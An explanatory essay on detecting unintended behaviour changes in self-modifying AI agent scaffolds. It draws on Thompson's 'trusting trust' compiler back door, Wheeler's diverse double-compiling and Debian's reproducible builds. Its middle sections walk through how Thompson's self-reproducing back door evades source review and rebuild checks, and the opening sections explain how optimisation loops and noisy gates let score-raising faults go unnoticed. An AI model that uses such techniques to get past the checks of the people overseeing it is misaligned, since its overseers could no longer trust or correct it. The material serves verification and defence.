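# Detecting behavioural changes in self-modifying agent scaffolds

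## What an agent scaffold is and what it means for its behaviour to change

A large language model takes in text and returns text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or recall yesterday's conversation. An AI agent combines such a model with ordinary software that supplies these abilities by sending the model instructions, carrying out the commands in its replies and returning the results. This software, with its prompts, tools and helper scripts, is the agent's scaffold, which many authors call a "harness". According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the agent starts and "harness" for the program that then runs it, but the two are hard to distinguish because running agents keep reassembling and extending their prompts and tools. In the broad sense, the scaffold is everything in an agent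 except the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the popularity of the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of engineering posts by the software company LangChain in early 2026.

Developers can edit a scaffold by hand, but some edits now come from optimisers, which are programs, often agents themselves, that propose changes to raise a score. In some systems the agent edits itself, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. After many such edits, the agent's owners need a way to check whether the latest version still does what they intended and whether it also does things nobody asked for.

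### A small agent and five edits

In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues write a working coding agent in about 60 lines of Python. Its system prompt tells the model to wrap any command in a marked block and to finish by running "exit". A loop sends the model the conversation so far and receives a reply. A parser consisting of a single text-matching pattern extracts the command from the marked block. A shell tool runs the command with a 30-second limit and returns its output, including error messages. The loop appends the reply and the output to a list of messages, then repeats. That list is both the agent's log and everything the model will see on the next turn.

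This simple design works well. *mini-swe-agent*, a package that follows the same plan, scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. But even in a program this small, every part can be edited in a way that looks harmless and leaves the agent working.

| Part | Edit | What could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Ask for shorter replies | The model writes out less reasoning before it acts and fails more of the hard tasks |
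| Loop | Pass every error to the model as text instead of stopping | A bug in the scaffold no longer halts the run, and the model tries to work around it |
| Parser | Take the last marked block in a reply instead of the first | Nothing, until a reply holds two blocks; then the agent runs a different command |
| Shell tool | Return normal output but leave out error messages | A failed command can look like a quiet success |
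| Log | Delete old messages to save money | The model loses the reasons for its earlier steps |

The loop edit comes from the tutorial itself, which adds that a developer might prefer to pass on known errors only.

Two of the others have close counterparts in a commercial product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced a run of user complaints to three changes in the software around the model; the API was unaffected. One change, meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour idle, was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning from the log once. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. The change got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own daily use, and engineers needed more than a week to find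 the cause. Another change added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the line included.

### The improvement loop

People made those edits. An optimiser makes them in a loop, and *Scale and Selection* (2026), a study of scaffolds for robot agents, sets out a typical one. The current version, the champion, runs on a fixed set of cases. An optimiser agent reads the records of those runs, picks one general cause of failure and makes one coherent change. The new version, the challenger, runs on the same cases, and a selection rule keeps one of the two. Then the next round begins. The model, the tasks and the code that decides whether a task succeeded stay frozen throughout. If Hₜ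 is the champion in round t and H′ₜ the challenger, then:

Hₜ₊₁ = H′ₜ if the rule accepts the challenger, and Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ otherwise.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, give the same rule for a family of systems, some of which also retrain the model. Other designs vary the steps. *StarHarness* (2026) runs checks that take little compute before the full evaluation: a candidate must stay within its permitted scope, load without error and solve one chosen task that the agent previously failed. In *PluginRSI* (2026), each candidate starts from the best version so far, which need not be the latest. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that "a frozen model is not a fixed agent." Where the model's weights never change, every lasting change in the agent is a change to the scaffold.

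A revision is a set of edits accepted or refused as a unit. Each accepted revision becomes the starting point for the next, so a fault in it passes to every later version until somebody removes it. The score does not protect against faults that the chosen tasks never trigger. For example, if no training task produces a reply with two command blocks, the altered parser does not lower the score and stays in the scaffold. A fault that raises the score is worse for the owner, because the loop selects for it.

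Removing a change also gets harder with time. If a later revision adds a prompt instruction to compensate for an altered parser, restoring the old parser breaks the agent. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that changes deeper in an agent influence more decisions and become harder to attribute or reverse. A fault can also leave the evidence incomplete. If a shell tool hides error messages, they will be missing from the records the optimiser uses for its next diagnosis. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list improvement without regression, meaning without losing something that used to work, among the field's open problems.

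### Correspondence and behaviour

Anyone who wants to trust a rebuilt scaffold has to establish that what runs corresponds to the source that somebody reviewed, and that this source behaves as intended.

The basic tool for correspondence is the cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length number, its digest. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest. The download page of *mini-swe-agent* lists digests for the files of version 2.2.8, and the one for the installable package begins 694df4de. A user who computes the same digest from their copy has the file that the developers uploaded.

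The match does not show that the developers built the file from the public source code. To check that, someone has to repeat the build and compare the results. The comparison only works if the build is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. A build that writes the current time into its output will fail the comparison even if nothing is wrong. Even a deterministic build can mislead if the build tools are compromised. Ken Thompson's compiler, for example, inserted a back door that did not appear in the compiler's own source code.

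Even if the bytes match, nothing follows about behaviour, because a hash is computed from a file's bytes without regard to what they do. The bug in Claude Code was in source that reviewers had read, and a flawless rebuild would have reproduced it. A careful reading of the source, in turn, is relevant to the running agent only if the agent was built from that source. Tests on the running agent are relevant whatever source it was built from, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

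For a scaffold, correspondence covers more than the main program file. The tutorial's shell tool passes the machine's settings to every command, so two byte-identical copies can act differently on two computers. The running system also includes the prompts the agent assembles during a run, the helper scripts it wrote earlier and the version of the model behind the interface.

### Which changes count as unintended

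A revision is behaviour-changing if it makes the scaffold do something observably different on at least one input; otherwise it is equivalent. Renaming a variable throughout the parser changes the hash but is normally equivalent. Taking the last block instead of the first is behaviour-changing, even though a thousand ordinary runs might never show it. A single input that produces different behaviour proves that a revision is behaviour-changing, but tests can prove equivalence only if they cover every possible input.

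Most revisions in an improvement loop should change behaviour, since that is how they raise the score. Calling a change unintended requires a statement of what was intended, made before looking at the change. The Claude Code episode includes both intended and unintended changes. Engineers deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut long waits. Users disliked the result and the company reversed it, but the software had worked as its designers meant it to. The log bug was different only because the design called for clearing once and the code cleared on every turn. Without that design, someone reading the code could have thought the repeated clearing was a thorough way to save money.

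Three things can serve as the fixed reference. A specification describes the behaviour in words or formal rules, and is useful only for the behaviour it covers. A test suite sets the expected outputs for particular inputs, but Zhou and colleagues note that "a passing test checks only selected behavior". An anchor version is a trusted earlier version against which all later ones are compared. This comparison reveals small losses that build up over many revisions, which comparing each version only with its immediate parent can miss. If a gate (a check that a revision must pass) tolerates a drop of half a point from parent to child, twenty revisions can lose ten points without one rejection, while a comparison with the anchor shows the full ten-point loss. However, the anchor has faults of its own, and the owners must decide which of its behaviours later versions may drop.

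The optimiser must not be able to edit the reference, whichever one the owners choose. *HarnessBank* (2026) therefore divides the scaffold into a mutable surface, which the optimiser may rewrite, and an immutable kernel, which can hold the evaluation and record-keeping code. It also keeps a set of test tasks out of every decision in the loop and uses them only at the end.

### Why two runs of an agent cannot simply be compared

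Two versions of the parser are easy to compare by giving both the same reply and checking whether they extract the same command. But the whole agent also contains a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every candidate token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, which should in theory make the process deterministic.

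In practice it is not, because rounding in computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations, which can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests into batches. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting shifts in token probabilities and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model could plausibly pick a different token. One different token can mean a different command, whose output then enters the log and affects everything after it.

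Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of an unchanged setup. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of solved tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across repetitions, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B's share ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. None of the three models is at today's frontier, so the exact spread may not carry over to frontier models. But with this much noise, a drop of the size that Anthropic found would be hard to see in a single pair of runs.

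The order of an agent's tool calls may be a steadier thing to compare than its score or its text. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six older models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Tool order was far more stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.69 for the arguments passed to the tools. Runs were also correct more often where tool order was more stable, at 90.2% in the more stable half of the conditions and 61.2% in the less stable half. Yagubyan concludes that tests should examine tool calls rather than wording. This is sensible for agents with many tools, but it helps little with the minimal agent described above. Its only tool is the shell, so the order of its tools never varies and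 any informative differences are in the arguments.

Two ways round the problem remain. A tester can replace the model with recorded replies, which makes the rest of the scaffold close to deterministic, so the two versions can be compared directly. This works for changes to the parser or the shell tool but not for changes to the prompt, because a real model would have answered a new prompt differently. Otherwise the tester has to run both versions many times and compare the distributions of results. Running each version once on many tasks is a weaker substitute. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) did this in its main experiment and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions' results differ. The test treats each outcome as fixed, so it does not show how much the results would change in a repeated run. The researchers repeated part of the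 experiment to measure this.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Noise forces every check to trade missed detections against false alarms. The detection rate is the share of bad (or behaviour-changing) revisions that a check rejects or flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless revisions that it rejects or flags. Judging a check takes both rates, since a gate that rejects everything detects every fault but also rejects every harmless revision. Comparing source hashes to judge behaviour comes close to such a gate, because it flags any edit, even a renamed variable. It is the right check only when no change is intended.

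A rough calculation illustrates the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real declines. Suppose repeated runs of one version have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues observed. Suppose also that a gate runs parent and child once each and rejects the child if it scores more than two points lower. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the gate rejects about 17% of revisions that perform the same as their parent and about 68% of those that lower the expected score by three points. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces the false-alarm rate to well below 1% and raises the detection rate to about 93%, but requires ten times as many runs.

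Suppose 200 revisions go through the single-run gate, and ten of them lower the score by three points each while the rest are equivalent. The gate will reject about seven of the ten and about 32 of the equivalent ones, so more than four in five of its rejections are false alarms. The other three bad revisions enter the lineage, the chain of parent versions from which every later scaffold descends.

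## Diverse double-compiling: checking a compiler that was built by itself

A compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Rebuilding a program and comparing the bytes is only as reliable a check as the compiler used, and the check can become circular when the program is itself a compiler. The Unix C compiler, for example, was written in C, so building it from source required an existing copy of the C compiler. If somebody had tampered with that copy, the tampering could carry over into the new one.

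In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to do this deliberately. He credits the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an older operating system.

### Thompson's attack

The attack relies on two properties of programs. The first is that a program can print its own source code. Such a program stores its text in a string and prints it twice, once as code and once as the string's content. Thompson pointed out that the program can also contain any amount of extra code, which it reproduces along with the rest.

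The other property is that a compiler's binary can contain information that is missing from its source. Thompson's example is the notation \v, which stands for the vertical tab, a character whose numeric code is 11. To add this notation to the compiler, a programmer must first write 11 in the compiler's source, because the existing binary does not accept \v yet. Once the new binary is in place, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v. The source then no longer contains the number, but each compiler binary passes it on to the next.

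An attacker can use the same route for a back door:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises the source of the login program and compiles an extra check into it, so that it also accepts a password of the attacker's choice.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into it, using the self-printing technique.
3. Compile this altered source with the normal compiler and install the resulting binary.
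4. Restore the original source.

From then on, compiling the clean login source produces a login program with a back door, and compiling the clean compiler source produces another subverted compiler. Reading the source does not reveal these additions, because they exist only in the binary.

Thompson actually built this compiler. In 2023 he sent the code to the programmer Russ Cox, who published it with annotations in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and its file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975. The subverted compiler calls an added function on every line of source it reads. When the function finds the line in the login program that encrypts the typed password, it appends a few statements that accept the password "codenih". Recognising the compiler's own source is harder, because some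 of the lines the function needs to alter could also occur in other programs, so it alters them only after finding a distinctive line. The function does nothing when a programmer asks the compiler to display its intermediate text, where the additions would be visible.

Cox ran the code on a simulated Unix system of the period. A clean compiler produced a binary of 10,724 bytes from the clean source file, and the subverted compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes from the same file. The subverted compiler reproduced itself byte for byte after one extra round of compiling, which removed a difference in a stored file name. A user who compiled the compiler with itself and compared the results would therefore see nothing wrong. Ordinary testing would probably miss the additions too, because they act on only two programs. Cox also wrote a version for the present-day Go compiler, and it too survived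 a rebuild from clean source.

Thompson's victims noticed something wrong with their compiler, although the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Countering “Trusting Trust”* (2006) that they never noticed the attack. Cox concludes from several accounts that a group at Bell Labs, which Thompson had induced to copy the compiler, became suspicious because a bug made it grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group eventually broke the self-reproduction and ended up with a clean compiler. The code that Thompson kept does not have this bug, so nobody should count on a similar slip from the next attacker. There is a defence against the attack, and Schneier was writing to draw attention to it, although he also wrote that "everyone knows that there’s no defense".

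### Compiling the compiler twice

The defence is called diverse double-compiling. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the original idea to Henry Spencer, who described it in a few sentences and never pursued it. David A. Wheeler developed it in a conference paper in 2005 and a doctoral dissertation in 2009. The paper covered only self-parented compilers, meaning those that compiled themselves from their own current source. The dissertation extended the method to compilers with a different parent, which is often just an earlier version. Its notation uses "c" for a compiler binary and "s" for source code:

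| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The compiler binary under test |
| sA | The source code that cA supposedly came from |
| cP | The parent, the compiler binary that supposedly turned sA into cA |
| sP | The source code of the parent |
| cT | The trusted compiler, a different compiler that is able to compile sP |

Let c(s, b) be the binary that results from compiling source s with compiler b. If the supplier's account is true, then cA = c(sA, cP). The tester builds the same thing by a route that involves neither cA nor cP:

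stage 1 = c(sP, cT)

stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1)

The tester then compares stage 2 with cA, byte for byte.

A regeneration check is a sensible first step. The tester repeats the supplier's build with the supplier's own parent compiler and checks that the result is cA. Passing proves little, as Thompson's compiler shows, but failing usually means that the tester has not reproduced the original build conditions, in which case the comparison with stage 2 would also fail.

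The comparison works even though the trusted compiler and the parent are different programs. If two C compilers each translate a short program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the result, the two binaries will almost certainly differ because the compilers choose instructions differently, but both will print 4. Similarly, the parent cP and stage 1 are both translations of sP, the source of a compiler, so their bytes probably differ, but they should do the same thing given the same input. Here the input is sA and the output is a binary. If nothing is wrong, the two outputs are identical.

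Diverse double-compiling assumes that two correct translations of one compiler will behave alike on one particular input. Wheeler says people keep misreading the method as an assumption that two different compilers will produce the same binary from the same source. He considers it an advantage if the trusted compiler generates code for a different type of processor. Because any computer can check whether two files are identical, the method avoids having to decide whether two different binaries always behave the same, which no general procedure can do.

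### A toy example

In a very small example, a compiler is its own parent, so sP and sA are the same source file, S. A rule in S translates the statement "add 1" as the machine instruction INC. S also uses "add 1" once in its own code, to move to the next line of the program it is translating. The trusted compiler, written by someone else, translates "add 1" as the longer instruction ADD 1, which has the same effect as INC.

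In the clean case, the binary cA contains INC where S has "add 1". The trusted compiler turns S into stage 1, which contains ADD 1 at that point and so differs from cA. But stage 1 is still a working translation of S, so it follows the rule in S to compile "add 1" to INC. When stage 1 compiles S, it therefore produces a stage 2 that contains INC and matches cA.

In the subverted case, cA contains INC plus a block of extra code, X, which adds a back door to the login program and copies itself into any compiler built from S. The trusted compiler has no code that recognises S, so neither stage 1 nor stage 2 contains X.

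| Step | Clean cA | Subverted cA |
|---|---|---|
| Binary under test | INC | INC + X |
| cA compiles S (regeneration check) | INC, which matches | INC + X, which matches |
| cT compiles S, giving stage 1 | ADD 1 | ADD 1 |
| Stage 1 compiles S, giving stage 2 | INC | INC |
| Stage 2 compared with cA | Match | Mismatch |

The trusted compiler does the same work in both columns because the tester never runs cA to build stage 2. With Thompson's compiler, the tester would finally compare a suspect binary of 12,918 bytes with a stage 2 of 10,724 bytes.

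If the parent is an earlier version, the reviewer has to read its source as well. Suppose an attacker hides self-reproducing code in the source of version 2 and removes it in version 3. A version 3 binary compiled with version 2 is subverted, although its own source is clean. A tester who builds stage 1 from the version 2 source will reproduce the subversion and find a match. Someone who reads only the latest source, or compares only the first and last versions in the lineage, will miss the attack.

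### What the proof assumes

Wheeler turned the argument into a formal proof, using an automated prover to produce the steps and a separate program to check them. He proved separately what follows from a match and when a match should occur, using different assumptions for each.

If the trusted compiler translates sP accurately, stage 1 does exactly what sP specifies, with nothing added, omitted or changed. If sP also specifies a compiler that translates sA accurately, stage 2 likewise does exactly what sA specifies. If cA has the same bytes as stage 2, then cA also does exactly what sA specifies.

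The test would be of little use if clean compilers regularly failed it, so Wheeler also proved that stage 2 and cA must be equal under normal conditions. These conditions include that cA was produced by compiling sA with cP, that cP is a true translation of sP, and that the compiler specified by sP is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA. If stage 2 and cA differ, at least one assumption is false, but the proof does not identify which one. The cause could be subversion or an unrecorded build option. Even a clean binary can fail if someone added unused bytes to the end of it.

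The parent compiler must produce deterministic output. It may use random numbers or parallel threads internally, provided that these do not affect the output or that the user can fix the random seed. Typical causes of failure are a recorded build time and an output order that depends on memory addresses. Two runs of the same build then produce different output, which the regeneration check will often reveal before the trusted compiler is used. The trusted compiler does not have to be deterministic. An agent that rebuilds its own scaffold takes the place of the parent compiler and would rarely meet the requirement for deterministic output.

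For this test, the parent's source is portable if it does not depend on choices that the language leaves to each compiler. The C standard, for example, guarantees only 16 bits for `int`, so a program that stores larger numbers in an `int` may work with one compiler and fail with another. If the source is not portable, the trusted compiler may reject it. Otherwise, stage 1 may behave slightly differently from the real parent, which produces the same mismatch on every run. The source may use unofficial language extensions if the trusted compiler supports them in the same way.

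The trusted compiler must translate sP accurately, with no trigger that affects this test. A trigger is a condition, such as recognising a particular source file, that sets off malicious code. An ordinary bug that affects sP will probably cause a crash or a mismatch, which wastes the tester's time but does not conceal an attack. But if the trusted compiler has a back door that makes the same change to stage 2 as the attacker made to cA, the test reports a match for a subverted compiler. The operating system, the tools that copy the files and the program that compares them could also cause a false match.

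Poor control over the build mainly causes false alarms, while a compromised trusted compiler can cause a missed detection.

### Why the trusted compiler need not be good

The trusted compiler only has to compile one program, sP, once. It can be slow, lack most of the features of a commercial compiler and contain bugs that do not affect sP. Wheeler adds that it could be malicious, if there is good reason to believe that its malicious code does not affect this test. For example, a compiler with a back door that targets banking software would work if the back door did not alter sP or the output of stage 1.

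A trusted compiler may be unsuitable for everyday work. More importantly, switching to it from cA would only mean placing complete trust in a different binary. Diverse double-compiling uses the trusted compiler to check cA, so an attacker must subvert both, in compatible ways, to escape detection. The attacker must also alter cA without knowing which compiler the defender will later choose, and the defender can repeat the test with several compilers or write a simple one for the purpose. Cox points out that the tester does not need to know which of the two compilers is suspicious. If the results agree, either both are clean or both contain the same back door.

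A match is therefore stronger evidence when the two compilers are less likely to share a back door. The best second compiler is one written by different people that has no code in common with cA. An old compiler also helps, provided the tester has a genuine old copy, because its developers are very unlikely to have planted a trigger for a program that did not exist yet. Running the test on a different operating system and processor protects against tampering in those parts.

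Diverse double-compiling will not reveal an ordinary bug if both compilers mistranslate the source in the same way. Even independently written compilers might share such a mistake. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. This concern does not extend to a back door that recognises and reproduces itself, because such a back door does not arise by accident in two places. The experiment also covered accidental errors over a million test inputs, whereas diverse double-compiling uses one pair of source files.

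### Three demonstrations

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. The regeneration check succeeded, but stage 2 did not match. Wheeler eventually traced the differences to two defects in tcc.

One defect concerned small negative numbers. A machine instruction can store such a number in one byte instead of four, and tcc checks whether a number is small enough by shortening it to one byte, extending it again and comparing the result with the original. When tcc compiled its own source, it mistranslated this comparison, so a tcc built by tcc used six-byte instructions in places where a tcc built by GCC used three-byte instructions with the same effect. The other defect was that tcc reserved 12 bytes for a type of decimal number that occupies only 10 and never set the remaining two, which then contained whatever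 happened to be in memory. The output therefore depended on the environment.

Neither defect mattered much to people using tcc, and the first was already on tcc's list of known problems, but both violated the conditions for a match. The mistranslation meant the parent was not a true translation of its source, and the unset bytes meant its output was not fully determined by its input. Wheeler changed the affected lines of source, and the two routes then gave identical files. One library format stores the time of compilation, so he compared the files that go into the library instead of the library itself.

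The experiment shows that the test can detect a few stray bytes. It is weaker evidence that tcc was clean, because GCC had also built the first tcc in the chain. If that copy of GCC had planted a back door in tcc, the back door could have appeared on both sides of the comparison.

To test the method on an actual attack, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers that Wolfgang Goerigk had written for research on such attacks. One was correct, and the other was malicious and inserted a back door when it compiled a login program. Both compiled an ordinary sample program correctly and could regenerate themselves from the correct source. With a separate Lisp system as the trusted compiler, stage 2 matched the correct binary and differed from the malicious one. A line-by-line comparison then revealed code that looked for the login program, which a normal compiler would not need. This is the most direct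 evidence that the method works, although it comes from a single small compiler that the tester already knew was subverted. Wheeler also cites a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz, who built an attack of this type for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin and applied the defence to it.

The last demonstration tested the method on GCC's C compiler to see whether it would work on a large compiler that people rely on. Wheeler originally planned to check the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but he could not reproduce it because the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it was built. He therefore built GCC 3.0.4 himself and used Intel's C compiler as the trusted one. Intel's compiler came from a separate company and was not under GCC's licence, so the two were unlikely to share much code.

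Again, the binaries did not match at first. The build stored the name of its working directory in the binary, so both routes had to use the same directory name. GCC's own build procedure caused a harder problem. Its documentation said that each stage rebuilt the whole compiler with the compiler from the previous stage, but the procedure skipped one internal library because the existing file was newer than its source, so the finished binary contained output from two compilers. After Wheeler forced the library to rebuild, stage 2 and the binary under test were bit-for-bit identical.

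The GCC trial showed that the method can handle an industrial compiler, but not that any copy of GCC in general use was clean, because Wheeler had made the tested binary for the experiment. Every mismatch in the tcc and GCC trials had an innocent cause that took a long time to find, and a first mismatch in practice is likely to be similar. A supplier who wants others to run the test has to record the build in detail and remove every source of variation, which is also the aim of work on reproducible builds.

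### The GNU Mes check

The first public use of diverse double-compiling that Wheeler knows of, apart from his own demonstrations, was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler combined with a Scheme interpreter. The operating system GNU Guix uses Mes as an early step in building everything else from source, so a back door in Mes could spread to the entire system.

The Mes developers compiled the Mes compiler on three Linux distributions (GNU Guix, Nix and Debian), with a different major version of GCC on each. They later repeated the test with tcc, although Wheeler notes that few details of that run are available. Every run produced the same Mes compiler, bit for bit.

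Wheeler welcomes the result but thinks it raises confidence only to a limited extent. The three distributions all used GCC, and they share other important components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. A back door that recognised Mes could have altered all three results in the same way if it entered GCC before the three versions diverged. The tests do make it unlikely that someone tampered with just one of the distributions. The tcc run is potentially the most valuable of the four as evidence against a back door in GCC's shared ancestry, because tcc is a different compiler. However, its value depends on details that are hard to find, such as which compiler built that copy of tcc. Wheeler reports that the developers hope to use a more varied set of compilers in future.

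### What a match allows a reviewer to conclude

A match means that a reviewer can rely on the compiler's source as a description of the binary. Wheeler says it does not guarantee that the compiler is free of malicious code, surprises or defects. His example is Microsoft Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which by default inserted calls into the programs it compiled to collect usage data, without clear documentation. Diverse double-compiling would typically not detect such behaviour, because if the code that adds the calls is in the compiler's source, stage 2 will contain it too and the two files will match.

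The same applies to malicious code written to look innocent. In 2003 somebody tried to add two lines to the Linux kernel that would have created a back door. The lines used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in C, where a reader would expect the double sign that compares two values. The developers caught it when they examined the change after their record-keeping tools showed a discrepancy. If the developers had accepted the lines, a kernel built from that source would have been a faithful translation of it. A reviewer could have inferred from a match that any back door had to be in the source, but would still have had to recognise it.

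This helps because programmers know how to read a compiler's source, whereas checking a large binary by hand is impractical. But the result covers only the files the tester compared. Someone could distribute a different binary and claim that it came from the same source, so a tester who reports a match should publish the hashes of both the binary and the source. The result also excludes any tool that the tester treated as outside the compiler. In the GCC demonstration, these included the assembler, which turns GCC's output into machine instructions, and the linker, which joins the pieces into a program. Thompson had warned that he could just as well have used an assembler for his attack. A tester can include such tools in the test by counting them as part of cA, and in principle can include the whole operating system, if the source is available and the build is under control.

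## Reproducible builds: independent rebuilds compared byte by byte

In Wheeler's trial on GCC, a directory name was enough to make two untampered builds differ. Since 2013, developers in what is now the Reproducible Builds project have been removing such differences from ordinary software, so that anyone can rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the published file.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of the specified artifacts. The source is usually one revision from version control or a source archive. The environment includes the versions of all dependencies, the configuration flags and any environment variables the build reads. The artifacts are the files that people install, so build logs may differ. The publisher decides which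 features of the environment have to match, and the project advises keeping that list short.

### How a check works

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, runs a public service that checks its own packages. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, describes the tools behind it. A check has four steps:

1. When a Debian build server compiles a package, it also writes a .buildinfo file, which records the exact version of every tool and library present.
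2. A program called rebuilderd, running on another machine, reads that file, fetches the same old versions, installs them in an isolated environment and repeats the build.
3. It compares the hash of the result with the hash of the package that Debian distributes.
4. If the hashes differ, a tool called diffoscope unpacks both files, layer by layer, and shows the differences in readable form, such as a line in a manual page that gives two different dates.

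A different person should run the second build on a different machine, because one compromised machine can put the same malicious code into both results. If several independent parties rebuild Debian's packages, an attacker who controls Debian's build server must also control the rebuilders to avoid a mismatch.

The rebuilders all install the same recorded tools, however, so a back door in the recorded compiler reaches every one of them. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki raise this objection in a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in June. A back door of this kind calls for diverse double-compiling.

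### Why honest builds differ

| Cause | What happens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into a program or archive | Use a fixed date, which many tools read from a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File order | Another disk lists the same files in a different order | Sort the list before using it |
| Build path | The compiler stores the name of the working directory | Build in a fixed directory, or have the compiler replace the name |
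| Locale and time zone | Sorting and date formats follow the user's settings | Set one locale and use UTC |
| Parallel scheduling | Tasks write their results in the order in which they finish | Sort the results, or run that step on one thread |
| Random seeds | A random number affects names or the order of a table | Fix the seed, or derive it from the source |
| Unset memory | The output includes bytes that the program never filled, as in Wheeler's trial on tcc | Give every value a starting content |
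| Downloads | The build fetches a file that later changes | Keep a copy with the source, or require a particular hash |

Levsen's slide on why rebuilds differ lists "timestamps" six times, then build paths and "all the rest", and adds that there might be back doors among the differences. Innocent differences are a security problem because a malicious one is harder to notice in a package that differs on every rebuild.

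Suppose a developer packs the files of a small agent with two commands:

```
date > agent/VERSION
tar -cf agent.tar agent
```

On a laptop in Berlin, `date` might write "Thu Mar 5 10:02:11 CET 2026". A minute later, a server in Tokyo would write a time after 18:03 in a different time zone. The `tar` command then stores each file's modification time, owner and permissions, and adds the files in whatever order the disk lists them. The two archives have different hashes even if every line of the agent's code is the same. This version removes the variation:

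```
date -u -d "@$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH" +%F > agent/VERSION
tar --sort=name --mtime="@$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH" \
    --owner=0 --group=0 --numeric-owner \
    --mode=u+rw,go=rX -cf agent.tar agent
```

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If the developer publishes the value 1767225600, both machines write "2026-01-01" and give every file that date. With the same version of `tar`, they should now produce the same archive. If a hash still differs, diffoscope lists little besides the change that matters.

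When developers cannot fix the build itself, they can use strip-nondeterminism to remove known variations from the finished file. Debian describes the tool as a temporary workaround. Some variation is intentional. The Linux kernel can require a digital signature on each add-on module. Builds that each generate a new signing key never match, but if the publisher keeps one secret key, outsiders cannot repeat the build. A proposal covered by Reproducible Builds (2026) in its March report would let the kernel check modules by hash instead. Making the signatures themselves deterministic can be dangerous because naive methods may reveal the private key, as Wheeler warned in a discussion covered by Reproducible Builds (2026) in May.

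### Debian's figures and its new rule

Debian packages go through two tests. In the older one, a service builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. For example, disorderfs, a file system from the Reproducible Builds project, shuffles directory listings. In June 2026, the project listed 36,485 packages (95.4%) as reproducible under this test for forky, the next Debian release, on standard 64-bit PC processors. For another 1,256 (3.3%), the two builds succeeded but differed, and most of the rest failed to build.

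The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the packages that Debian actually distributes. It is the more lenient test, because it copies the original environment, but only this comparison can reveal a compromised build server. Two matching builds in a test laboratory say nothing about the file on the download site. Levsen reported these results in May 2026:

| Packages | Share reproduced | Source packages that failed |
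|---|---|---|
| forky, 64-bit PC | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky, independent of processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| trixie (the current stable release), 64-bit PC | 95.6% | 803 |
| trixie, independent of processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie security updates, 64-bit PC | 82.7% | 15 |

The low figure for security updates comes from a small set of packages, but users have to install these updates quickly, with little time to scrutinise them.

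On 9 May 2026, Debian began using the test to help decide which packages can enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. It now blocks new packages that fail to reproduce, and new versions of packages that used to reproduce and no longer do. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced the change with the words "Debian must ship reproducible packages", which Debian's policy had only recommended since 2017. However, packages already in testing that never reproduced may stay for now, maintainers can ask for an exemption, and the release team can ignore results for particular processors.

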